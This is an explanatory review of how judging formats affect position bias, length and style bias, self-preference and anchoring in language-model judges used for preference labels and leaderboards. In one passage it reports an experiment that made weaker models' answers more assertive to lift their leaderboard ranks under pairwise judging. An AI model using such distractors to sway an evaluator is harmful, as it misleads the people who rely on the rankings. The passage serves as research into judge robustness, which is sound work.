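# How judging format and judge reasoning affect position bias, length bias and self-preference in AI preference labels

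## What are the judging formats, and what are the three biases?

Developers can use a large language model to grade text. They give it a question and one or more answers, ask which answer is better or how good an answer is, and use the reply in place of a human rating. A model in this role is a judge, and the literature mostly calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges are used to rank chatbots on leaderboards and to produce preference labels, which record which of two answers is better and can be used to train other models. Much of the attraction is price. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

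A judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to the quality of an answer. Researchers have found judges that favour an answer for its place in the prompt, for its length, or because the judge itself wrote it. The strength of each bias may depend on the judging format.

### From verdict to preference label

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better answer in each pair, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the outputs of the model in training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback works the same way, except that an AI judge compares the answers instead of people.

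In the procedure of Lee and colleagues, the prompt contains instructions, a source text and two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2, and it ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescale them to sum to one. They then swap the candidates, repeat the process and average the results. This gives a soft label, for example 0.6 to 0.4, which the reward model learns to reproduce. On a summarisation task, they started from a model they had fine-tuned on example summaries. Human raters preferred the model trained on the judge's labels to this starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. The judge's labels were therefore good enough to train on, but a reward model learns any regularity in its labels, including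 a preference for long answers if the judge has one.

The same researchers also tried training without a reward model. In this method, the judge scores one output at a time from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1 to use as the reward.

### One question in three formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set out the three formats that most later work uses. It also introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that researchers still use to test judges. One example from the paper, which is useful for comparing the formats, asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Answer A correctly gives 19 in a single sentence. Answer B is longer. It works through two cases and correctly finds that −15 < x < 5, then begins to list the integers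 from −14 to 4 but miscounts them as 20.

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains the question and both answers. It tells the judge to weigh criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, then finish with A, B, or C for a tie. That letter is used directly as the preference label. When Zheng and colleagues gave this pair to GPT-4 and told it to solve the problem independently first, it reproduced B's working, including the miscount, and chose B. It had answered 19 when given only the question. Some versions of the format allow no tie, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad".

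In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer separately, in a prompt with the question and only that answer. If A scores 6 and B scores 8, the label favours B. Equal scores, which are common, make a tie. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open-weight judges answers that they had matched in quality. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% in the pairwise format. A tie is the right result for matched answers, but when answers differ slightly, such coarse scores miss a real difference, which is the weakness Zheng and colleagues saw in single scores. Weighting the possible scores by their probabilities, as in the reward calculation above, recovers some of the lost detail, since 7.3 and 7.1 no longer both round to 7.

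Scores also can't produce circular preferences, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found such preferences in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Pairwise judging also requires more calls to the judge. Ten answers need ten scores, but they form 45 pairs, which take 90 calls if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

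Reference-guided judging adds a reference answer to the prompt. Here the reference would give 19, and the judge would only have to check each answer against it. The judge still outputs a letter or a number, and the label follows as before, so this format can be combined with either of the other two. The reference can come from an answer key, a person or a model. Zheng and colleagues had the judge write it in a separate call, before seeing either answer, so that neither answer could mislead it.

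The judging format depends on what the prompt contains, not on whether the judge outputs a number. Zheng and colleagues tried a prompt that shows both answers and asks for a score for each. This is still pairwise judging, because the answers appear in an order and the judge can compare them.

The format is also separate from the judge's own properties, such as its size, whether it was specially trained to judge, and whether it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Published studies do not always separate format from these properties. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Lee and colleagues read off the probabilities sometimes with a written rationale and sometimes without. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges and switched off the built-in reasoning of the seven that had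 it. All three set-ups count as pairwise, and a difference between their results could come from the reasoning as easily as from anything else. A fair test of format keeps the judge and its reasoning instructions the same and changes only what the prompt shows.

### The three biases and how to measure them

Position bias is favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compares two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 judged the pair in both orders and each time called the first answer more detailed. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls a preference for the first answer primacy and a preference for the last answer recency, and reports that the same judge can show primacy on some tasks and recency on others.

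Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is favouring a longer answer more than its content justifies. Longer answers often do contain more, and a judge that rewards them for it has made no mistake. To separate length from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the original ones. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

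Unlike the padding test, the next two measurements don't hold content fixed, so they are harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues correlated the length gap between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge, including models from early 2026. Yet *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that when a judge gives two answers nearly equal scores, the longer one wins between 55% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge. These results need not conflict, because the correlation covers all pairs under a single prompt, including those where one answer is clearly better, while a mild preference for length is most likely to change the verdict when the answers are close.

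Self-preference is a judge favouring its own output, and it is a bias only when that output is not better. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is therefore not enough to show bias. If a judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs and that answer was better in 70, the count shows no bias. A weaker model could pick its own answer in only 40 pairs and still be biased, if it deserved to win 25. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work that asked a model whether its own text beat another's. Zheng and colleagues had already faced this problem. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion, because both models also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Controlled studies need an outside verdict on the same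 answers, such as the ranks from other models' judges that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses.

Most tests of a judge change one thing and check whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test suite on this principle in *Justice or Prejudice?*. Experimenters often add a distractor to an answer, meaning a feature irrelevant to the stated criterion, such as a confident tone. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when only the irrelevant feature does. For tests of order, position consistency is instead the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Neither measure needs an answer key, but position-consistent accuracy does, because it is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the *correct* answer in both orders.

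Position-consistent accuracy can never exceed position consistency, because a judge that is right in both orders has also chosen the same answer twice. In the other direction nothing follows. Imagine a judge that always picks the longer answer. Its position consistency is 100%. If the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs, its position-consistent accuracy is 50%, and on pairs like the integer question it is zero. (A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict gets 50% and 25%.)

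The same gap appeared in a real judge, GPT-4. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples of good judgments to its prompt, its position consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

Stability across repeated runs is even weaker evidence that a judge is unbiased, because a judge that always chose the first slot would be perfectly stable. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where the maximum is 1, yet one slot's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

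### Noise and systematic error

A small model shows why the three biases do different damage to a set of labels. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to any actual judge:

P(A labelled better) = sigmoid(d + p·o + l·ΔL + s·ΔS)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, and zero into 0.5. The quality gap d is positive when A is better. The order o is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. ΔL is the length of A minus the length of B, and ΔS is +1 if the judge wrote A, −1 if it wrote B and 0 if it wrote neither. The weights p, l and s give the strength of the three biases. When all three are zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into rankings. Researchers fit similar formulas to real verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses one with terms for position and for features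 such as length, and *DIAL* (2026) gives each judge its own order term, a device that dates back to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

Suppose A is moderately better, with d = 0.5. An unbiased judge then labels A better with probability 0.62. The table adds a position weight of p = 1 and a length term of l·ΔL = −1 (A is the shorter answer), first separately and then together.

| Judge | A first | B first | Average |
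|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Position only | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Length only | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Position and length | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Position bias shifts the single verdict a long way, but in opposite directions in the two orders, so the average of 0.60 is close to the unbiased 0.62. However strong the position bias, labels in random order still favour the better answer on average, because the average of the two orders is 1/2 + [sigmoid(p + d) − sigmoid(p − d)]/2, which is above 1/2 whenever d is positive.

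They favour it less as p rises, though. At p = 4 the average falls to 0.51, and finding the better answer would take nearly 200 times as many independent labels as with an unbiased judge, compared with about 1.6 times as many at p = 1. Random order therefore turns position bias mostly into noise, and enough noise makes a judge look almost unable to tell good answers from bad ones. In *OSCAR* (2026), a model fitted without a position term increasingly underestimates the judge's sensitivity to quality as the position effect rises from 0 to 4. At 4, the estimate is 0.08, although the true value is 1. With a position term in the model, the estimate stays at 1.

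All this assumes that the order is random. If a developer always puts the new model's answer first, the position term has the same sign in every comparison, so it no longer cancels. For actual judges, p also isn't constant. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* found that three judges picked the first answer 61–66% of the time, and that averaging over both orders reduced the effect on model ratings but didn't remove it.

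Unlike position bias, length bias does not change when the answers are swapped. The probability is 0.38 in either order, so the label is wrong more often than not. More labels do not help, because a reward model trained on a million of them only estimates the 0.38 more precisely than one trained on a thousand. The authorship term is also unaffected by order, so self-preference is likewise a systematic error wherever the judge's own answers are among the candidates.

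A common remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and accept a winner only when the two verdicts agree. In the illustrative model, if the two verdicts are independent draws, the order term cancels exactly, because multiplying the odds for the two orders gives e^(d+p) × e^(d−p) = e^(2d). The surviving labels favour A with probability 0.73, which is better than the unbiased judge does in one try, but the verdicts disagree on 58% of pairs, which therefore get no label. With the length term of −1 added, the surviving labels favour A with probability 0.27, worse than the 0.40 that the same judge averages over the two orders without filtering. Keeping only the consistent verdicts strengthens any preference the judge shows in both orders, and in this example length affects that preference more than quality does.

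The same structure determines which biases an experiment can measure. Asking the judge to compare the answers in both orders reveals p, because only o changes; *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives this as the reason the data can identify a position effect. It doesn't reveal l or s, because their effects look exactly like a difference in quality. Measuring length bias requires changing the length without changing the content, and measuring self-preference requires a measure of answer quality that doesn't come from the judge.

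## How does the format change position bias?

Position bias in the usual sense requires two answers in one prompt, so the early measurements all come from pairwise judging. Zheng and colleagues generated 80 pairs of very similar answers by putting each first-turn question of MT-Bench to GPT-3.5 twice, then had three judges compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When the order changed the verdict, the judges usually favoured the first answer. Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A" rather than the first position. When the assistants were renamed, it gave the same verdict in 56.2% of pairs, and its remaining bias mostly favoured the second answer.

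### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Those three judges are now obsolete, and 80 pairs is a small sample. Shi and colleagues ran the same kind of test with fifteen judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. On MT-Bench, they paired answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B, and the judge had to pick a winner. On DevBench, they paired answers from ten models with a human solution and allowed ties. They report over 150,000 judgments in the abstract but more than 100,000 in the method section.

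They report position consistency and two other measures. Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt that return the most common verdict, averaged over prompts. Preference fairness measures the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to +1 for one that always picks the second. Its formula weights the number of pairs that show recency, R, and the number that show primacy, P, by their shares of all inconsistent pairs, then subtracts the second from the first. The result, (R² − P²)/(R + P), simplifies to R − P, so after rescaling, preference fairness is the share of pairs that show recency minus the share that show primacy.

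| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
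| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

A judge can have a preference fairness near zero and still be affected by order. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs, but these changes favored the first position about as often as the second.

Randomness accounts for only part of these changes. With three repeats and two options, the chance that two identical calls disagree is 2 × (1 − repetition stability). For GPT-4o that chance is about zero, yet swapping the answers changed 24% of its verdicts. Claude 3 Opus has a repetition stability of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.70, so two identical calls disagree 10% of the time, while swapping the answers changed 30% of its verdicts.

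The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored neither position on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second on DevBench, while Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in about three quarters of the DevBench pairs. A correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

Newer judges still show position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one. Order changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs, with a much weaker lean toward one position. Across the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), an average of 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped.

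### Telling position bias from noise

The rate of reversals can still be informative when developers have only one call per order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders. The judges reversed, naming a different winner when the order changed, on 55.4% of the pairs. If a judge has a stable preference for one answer and picks it with probability a in each call, whatever the order, it reverses with probability 2a(1 − a), which can't exceed 50%. A judge that follows only position and picks the first slot with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. The Gemma 2 judges reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which fits q of about 0.88.

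When the reversal rate is below 50%, reversals alone can't distinguish noise from position bias. The Llama and Qwen judges, at 47.3% and 42.1%, could be noisy, mildly position-biased or both. Repeated calls in each order can separate the two, and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used them to split disagreement by source. Order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, but random variation between calls made up 76.3% and 88.5% of all disagreement for the paper's Qwen and GPT-OSS judges. If a judge's disagreement is mostly random, a developer who sees many failed swaps would gain more from extra calls than from treating position bias.

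### Why close pairs suffer most

Position bias changes the most verdicts when the answers are close in quality. In a further test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs that set GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The rate was 73.8% when GPT-3.5 was paired with Vicuna-13B and 67.5% when it was paired with Claude-v1, which is nearly its equal. The rate also varied by subject, from 86% on mathematics and coding to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

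Shi and colleagues found the same pattern over many more pairs. When they plotted position consistency against a model's win rate, the curve was lowest near 50% and rose toward both ends. But they measured the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, counting every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a model consistently wins a share w of its pairs and consistently loses a share l, the gap is |w − l|/2. A gap of 0.4 is then impossible unless the judge was consistent on at least 80% of pairs. Part of the curve's shape follows from this definition, so the curve can't show how strong the relationship is. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues is small, but it avoids this flaw by sorting pairs according to which models wrote the answers.

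A constant pull toward one slot is enough to produce this relationship. In the illustrative model of the previous section, the order term p is constant and competes with the quality gap d. With p = 1, the judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 39% of pairs when d = 0, on 87% when d = 3 and on 98% when d = 5, because a large quality gap usually outweighs the pull. A benchmark made up mostly of pairs with large quality gaps will therefore make a judge look less biased than it is on two samples from the same model, a common kind of pair in preference training.

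Running each comparison in both orders has its largest effect on these same pairs. Zheng and colleagues record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Awuni and colleagues point out that this cancels verdicts based purely on position but also erases any real preference on those pairs.

When a win requires agreement between the two orders, position bias can reduce the number of correct labels. Suppose two judges both choose the correct answer 70% of the time. The first does so in either order, while the second always chooses it when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The first judge gives 49% correct labels, 9% wrong ones and 42% ties. The second gives 40% correct labels, none wrong and 60% ties. Feng and colleagues show more generally that position dependence can push balanced votes into ties even when the judge favours the correct answer on average. The way ties are handled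 can then strongly affect the result of an experiment. In their test of a lower sampling temperature, settling split votes by a coin toss instead of abstaining changed the estimated effect on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

Whether the extra ties do harm depends on whether the answers differ in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish correct ties between equivalent answers from ties that hide a difference people can see. They drew the distinction for prompts that tell a judge to ignore citations, but it applies equally to ties from swapping. Zheng and colleagues' judges always returned a tie on identical answers, which is correct. A tie label on a pair with a small but real difference would train a reward model to score the answers equally.

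Graded verdicts preserve some of this information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a five-step scale from +2, for "A much better", to −2, for "B much better". If q is the preference for the answer that starts in slot A and b is the preference for slot A itself, the first verdict is q + b and the verdict after the swap is −q + b. Half the difference between the verdicts gives q, and half the sum gives b. Suppose the verdicts are +2 and +1. The tie rule discards the pair because the preferred answer changed with the order. The formula gives b = 1.5 and q = 0.5, which is a strong bias toward slot A and a slight preference for the answer that started there. The formula assumes equal steps and becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, also preserves information about the strength of the preference.

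### Order inside a pointwise prompt

Showing a judge only one answer at a time avoids position bias because there are no answers to order. Asking for two scores in a pairwise prompt does not avoid it. When Zheng and colleagues did this, GPT-4's consistency across answer orders fell from 65.0% to 51.2%, although GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%.

A pointwise prompt presents only one answer, but it often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reversed this list to run from 5 down to 1, changing nothing else. Between 20% and 46% of scores changed, depending on the judge and the dataset, typically by about one point. Replacing the numerals with letter grades changed 18–37% of scores. These rates show that the scores are unstable, but not whether a judge favours a particular position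 in the list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested for position bias in rubric scoring by treating the rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge picks the description that fits. The last option is normally 5, and many answers deserve a 5, so a judge that often picks the last option is not necessarily biased. To separate position from score, they presented each item with ten versions of the rubric, made up of the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Every score then appears exactly twice in every position, so a judge that went only by the descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers.

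Six open-weight judges scored 2,816 items from four datasets in this way. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The direction of the bias mostly stayed the same across datasets, so it seems to depend on the judge. These departures from an expected 20% are smaller than the pairwise bias found by Awuni and colleagues, whose panel of judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time against an expected 50%, but the two studies used different models.

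Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias practically unchanged. Sampling temperature had no effect, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, cut the strength of the bias by about a third. Changing the length of the scale did not eliminate the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five score options, and for Gemma 3 27B it nearly doubled when the number of options rose from five to nine.

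Averaging over different orders works better than repeating one order, although its benefit for accuracy is uneven. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the average over ten balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than the average of ten readings in one fixed order, by up to 0.083. Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8%.

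When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, a criterion's place in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This may happen because the scores a judge has already written influence the later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that a high score on one attribute raised the next attribute's score by more than the real correlation between the two would justify.

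### Earlier scores in the prompt

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of a previously seen number on later judgments. An AI judge may see such a number when it scores a revised answer and the prompt includes the previous version's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, scored from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained no history. In another, it described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. Since the text was the same, a judge unaffected by the history should have given the same score in both conditions.

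Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the history was present. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but did not detectably change for Llama 3.1 8B. With a pass mark of 4, the share of answers accepted fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. On a separate set of marketing messages with human labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier classifier's errors when the prompt contained no history, and 11.3% when it included the wrong label.

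It is less clear whether the prior score itself pulls the new score toward it. On one creative-writing task, the history lowered GPT-4.1's average score from 5.00 to 4.36. The first digit of the score was usually 5 without the history and almost always 4 with it, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summarisation task, the new score did rise by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score. The full history also included an attempt number, so the drop can't be attributed to the prior score alone. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the effect of a high one is unknown. In the summarisation task, a warning to disregard the history stopped the new score from rising with the prior score, but the overall drop remained (0.46 points, against 0.43 without the warning). On the marketing messages, the same warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy.

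Batching, where a judge scores many items in one prompt to save money, reintroduces an order among the answers. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) reassigned the same 2,000 items to different random batches of 25, and 6–22% of decisions changed, depending on the model and task. Shuffling within a batch only partly fixes this, because the verdict also depends on which other items are present. More than half of the changes remained after majority votes over nine shuffles.

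When a judge rates items in sequence, its earlier verdicts do not always bias later ones in the same direction. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash read 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted 73.0% of those that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this 6.4-point gap, possibly as much as 3.4 points, arises because fewer good proposals remain once one has been judged. *AMEL* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with rejections following rejections, but the clearly bad items came last in that test. It found no significant drift when good and bad items alternated.

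### Which order effects reach the preference label

Pointwise judging shows the judge one answer per prompt, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. The order of the options in the rubric still can, but it distorts preference labels less than the size of its effect on scores suggests. Position bias in pairwise judging helps one answer at the other's expense. If the highest score comes last in a pointwise rubric and the judge favors the last option, both answers' scores rise, and equal increases cancel when the developer compares them. This works only if the judge sees the same rubric order for both answers, so a developer who shuffles the rubric should do so once per pair, not once per answer. The cancellation also fails near the top of the scale, where answers that deserve a 4 and a 5 may both receive a 5.

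Xu and colleagues report a larger effect on rankings. Switching from the fixed order to the average of ten orders changed which of four answers ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. Position bias probably explains only part of this, since GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position preference but still changed its top answer on 21–38% of prompts. Scoring answers ten times in a fixed order tends to give the same whole number each time, while averaging scores from ten different orders gives fractions, which can break ties left by the fixed order.

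Anchoring is more dangerous in this respect because the history may accompany only one of the two answers. If a developer compares a revised answer shown with its old score to a fresh answer without one, a drop of 0.4 to 0.7 points affects only the revised answer. Swapping can't reveal this because there is no order to swap, but deleting the history from the prompt prevents it. A pairwise prompt that includes old scores can have the same problem, in addition to its order effect.

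Reference-guided judging keeps the order effects of the format it builds on. In a pairwise prompt with a reference answer, one candidate still appears before the other, so the developer still has to run both orders. In a pointwise prompt, the rubric still has an order, and a reference labelled with a score of 5 adds another number that the judge reads before giving its own score.

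## Does comparing two answers side by side strengthen length and style bias?

Pairwise judging might strengthen length and style bias even after a developer has averaged out the order effect. If two answers are both correct and one sounds more confident, a judge that sees them together may find no difference except tone, whereas a judge that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare the tone with. Tripathi and colleagues ran the most direct test, showing the same judges the same answers in both formats.

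### Three distractors in two formats

The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the pairwise format, a judge chose A, B or a tie, and the researchers combined its probabilities from both answer orders. In the pointwise format, it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

One of the two datasets, IFEval-TweakSet, contains 400 prompts with answers that a program can check. Each prompt has a question and three formatting instructions, such as using bullet points or including a certain keyword. The judge has to assess only the formatting, and both judging prompts tell it to ignore length. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an answer that follows all three instructions, along with versions that add a distractor and still follow them. The distractors were assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (wordy, complex language) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive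 agreement). On these matched pairs, the pairwise judges often preferred the version with the distractor instead of calling a tie. Assertiveness swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often favoured prolixity.

The other dataset was MT-Bench. Its answers are open-ended and can't be checked by a program, so the researchers measured changes in the verdict instead. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to include a distractor. They told o3-mini not to change the facts and figures, including any mistakes. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

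| Judge | Assertiveness, pairwise / pointwise | Prolixity, pairwise / pointwise | Sycophancy, pairwise / pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% / 9.5% | 31.0% / 8.0% | 34.0% / 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% / 7.0% | 39.0% / 12.0% | 32.0% / 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% / 11.0% | 35.5% / 9.0% | 37.5% / 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% / 8.5% | 35.2% / 8.0% | 36.0% / 10.2% |

The average rate is about 35% for pairwise judging and 9% for pointwise. The lowest pairwise rate (25.5%) is above the highest pointwise rate (12.0%).

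The prolixity column does not measure length bias. Tripathi and colleagues define prolixity as greater verbosity and more complex vocabulary, and their rewriting prompt for MT-Bench asks for dense, sophisticated, expert-level language without asking for more words. The answers got longer as a side effect. In one example, a 12-word sentence saying that 15 people got on a bus became a 20-word one in which "the initial embarkation at the terminal comprised 15 individuals". A judge might prefer the second sentence for its length, vocabulary or academic tone.

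The average pairwise flip rates for the three distractors are also very similar, at 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%, even though flattery and academic prose have little in common. Part of the effect may therefore come from the rewriting itself. Some of the original answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have tidied up clumsy sentences while changing the tone. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite, with no distractor, to measure how many verdicts change for that reason. The rewriting can't easily explain the gap between the formats, since both used the same rewrites, but 35% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of tone alone.

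Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could exploit the effect on a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by each format, made the answers of each ranking's three lowest models more assertive, and ranked all six again. Under pairwise judging, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably, while the pointwise ranking changed much less. However, the pointwise ranking was badly wrong even before the answers were changed, because it placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

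### Coarse scores as a rival explanation

On the equal-quality pairs of IFEval-TweakSet, pointwise judges produced ties 85–93% of the time, against 2–7% in the pairwise format. The higher tie rate may reflect less bias, but a judge can also produce ties because its scale is too coarse to register a preference that it does have.

Suppose a judge's underlying estimate of an answer's quality is 5.1, and a confident tone raises it to 5.3. If the judge reports whole numbers, both versions get a 5 and the label is a tie. If the same judge compares the two versions directly and has to pick one, it picks the confident version. The distractor has had exactly the same effect on the judge in both formats, but the pointwise labels look robust and the pairwise ones look biased. (Tripathi and colleagues' pairwise judges could have declared a tie, but they seldom did.)

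Rounding can account for very high tie rates. If the underlying estimates are spread evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.2 points changes the rounded score in 20% of cases and leaves a tie in the other 80%. A tie rate of 85–93% would correspond to a shift of 0.07 to 0.15 points. The shift could also be larger, because these answers follow every instruction and many of them probably deserve a 7, and a judge can't give an 8 for confidence.

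Whether this happened depends on how the researchers calculated the scores. They say they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, as Lee and colleagues did. That would give values like 5.1 and 5.3, and two such averages would almost never match exactly. Yet the researchers define a tie as two identical scores and report ties for most pairs, so they presumably rounded the scores at some stage they don't describe.

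Rounding would also lower the pointwise flip rate on MT-Bench. If the losing answer has a 5 and the winner a 6, a distractor that adds a full point produces a tie, which doesn't count as a flip. The loser needs a 7 to win, whereas in a pairwise comparison the judge only has to find it slightly better. The figures of 35% and 9% therefore reflect both how strongly the distractor affects the judge and how large an effect must be to change the label.

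Pointwise scores can hide a preference that direct comparison reveals. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 study of models that judge recorded speech, reports that adding a second of silence to both ends of a clip barely changed the pointwise scores of one judge, UniSRM. In direct comparisons, though, UniSRM's preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 is neutral. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties, so this is not a general rule about silence.

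### When the confident answer breaks the instructions

Tripathi and colleagues ran another test, whose results are harder to explain by rounding. They paired IFEval-TweakSet answers that follow all three formatting instructions with answers that break one, two or all three, then made only the worse answer in each pair more assertive. They measured how often each of two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, ranked the better answer higher.

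Without the added confidence, judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the worse answer broke several instructions. Adding confidence sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, most of all when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

Coarse scores can't produce this pattern by themselves, because rounding can turn a small lead into a tie but not into a lead for the other answer. Suppose the better answer has an underlying quality of 5.8 and the worse one 4.9, and confidence adds 1.2 to the worse one, raising it to 6.1. A pairwise judge picks the worse answer, while a pointwise judge gives both a 6. The pointwise judge would rank the better answer higher only if confidence added less than the quality gap of 0.9. If the pairwise judge reverses that ranking on the same pair, then apart from random error,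 confidence must count for more relative to quality in the pairwise format. The objection about coarse scores doesn't apply if the researchers used unrounded scores in this test.

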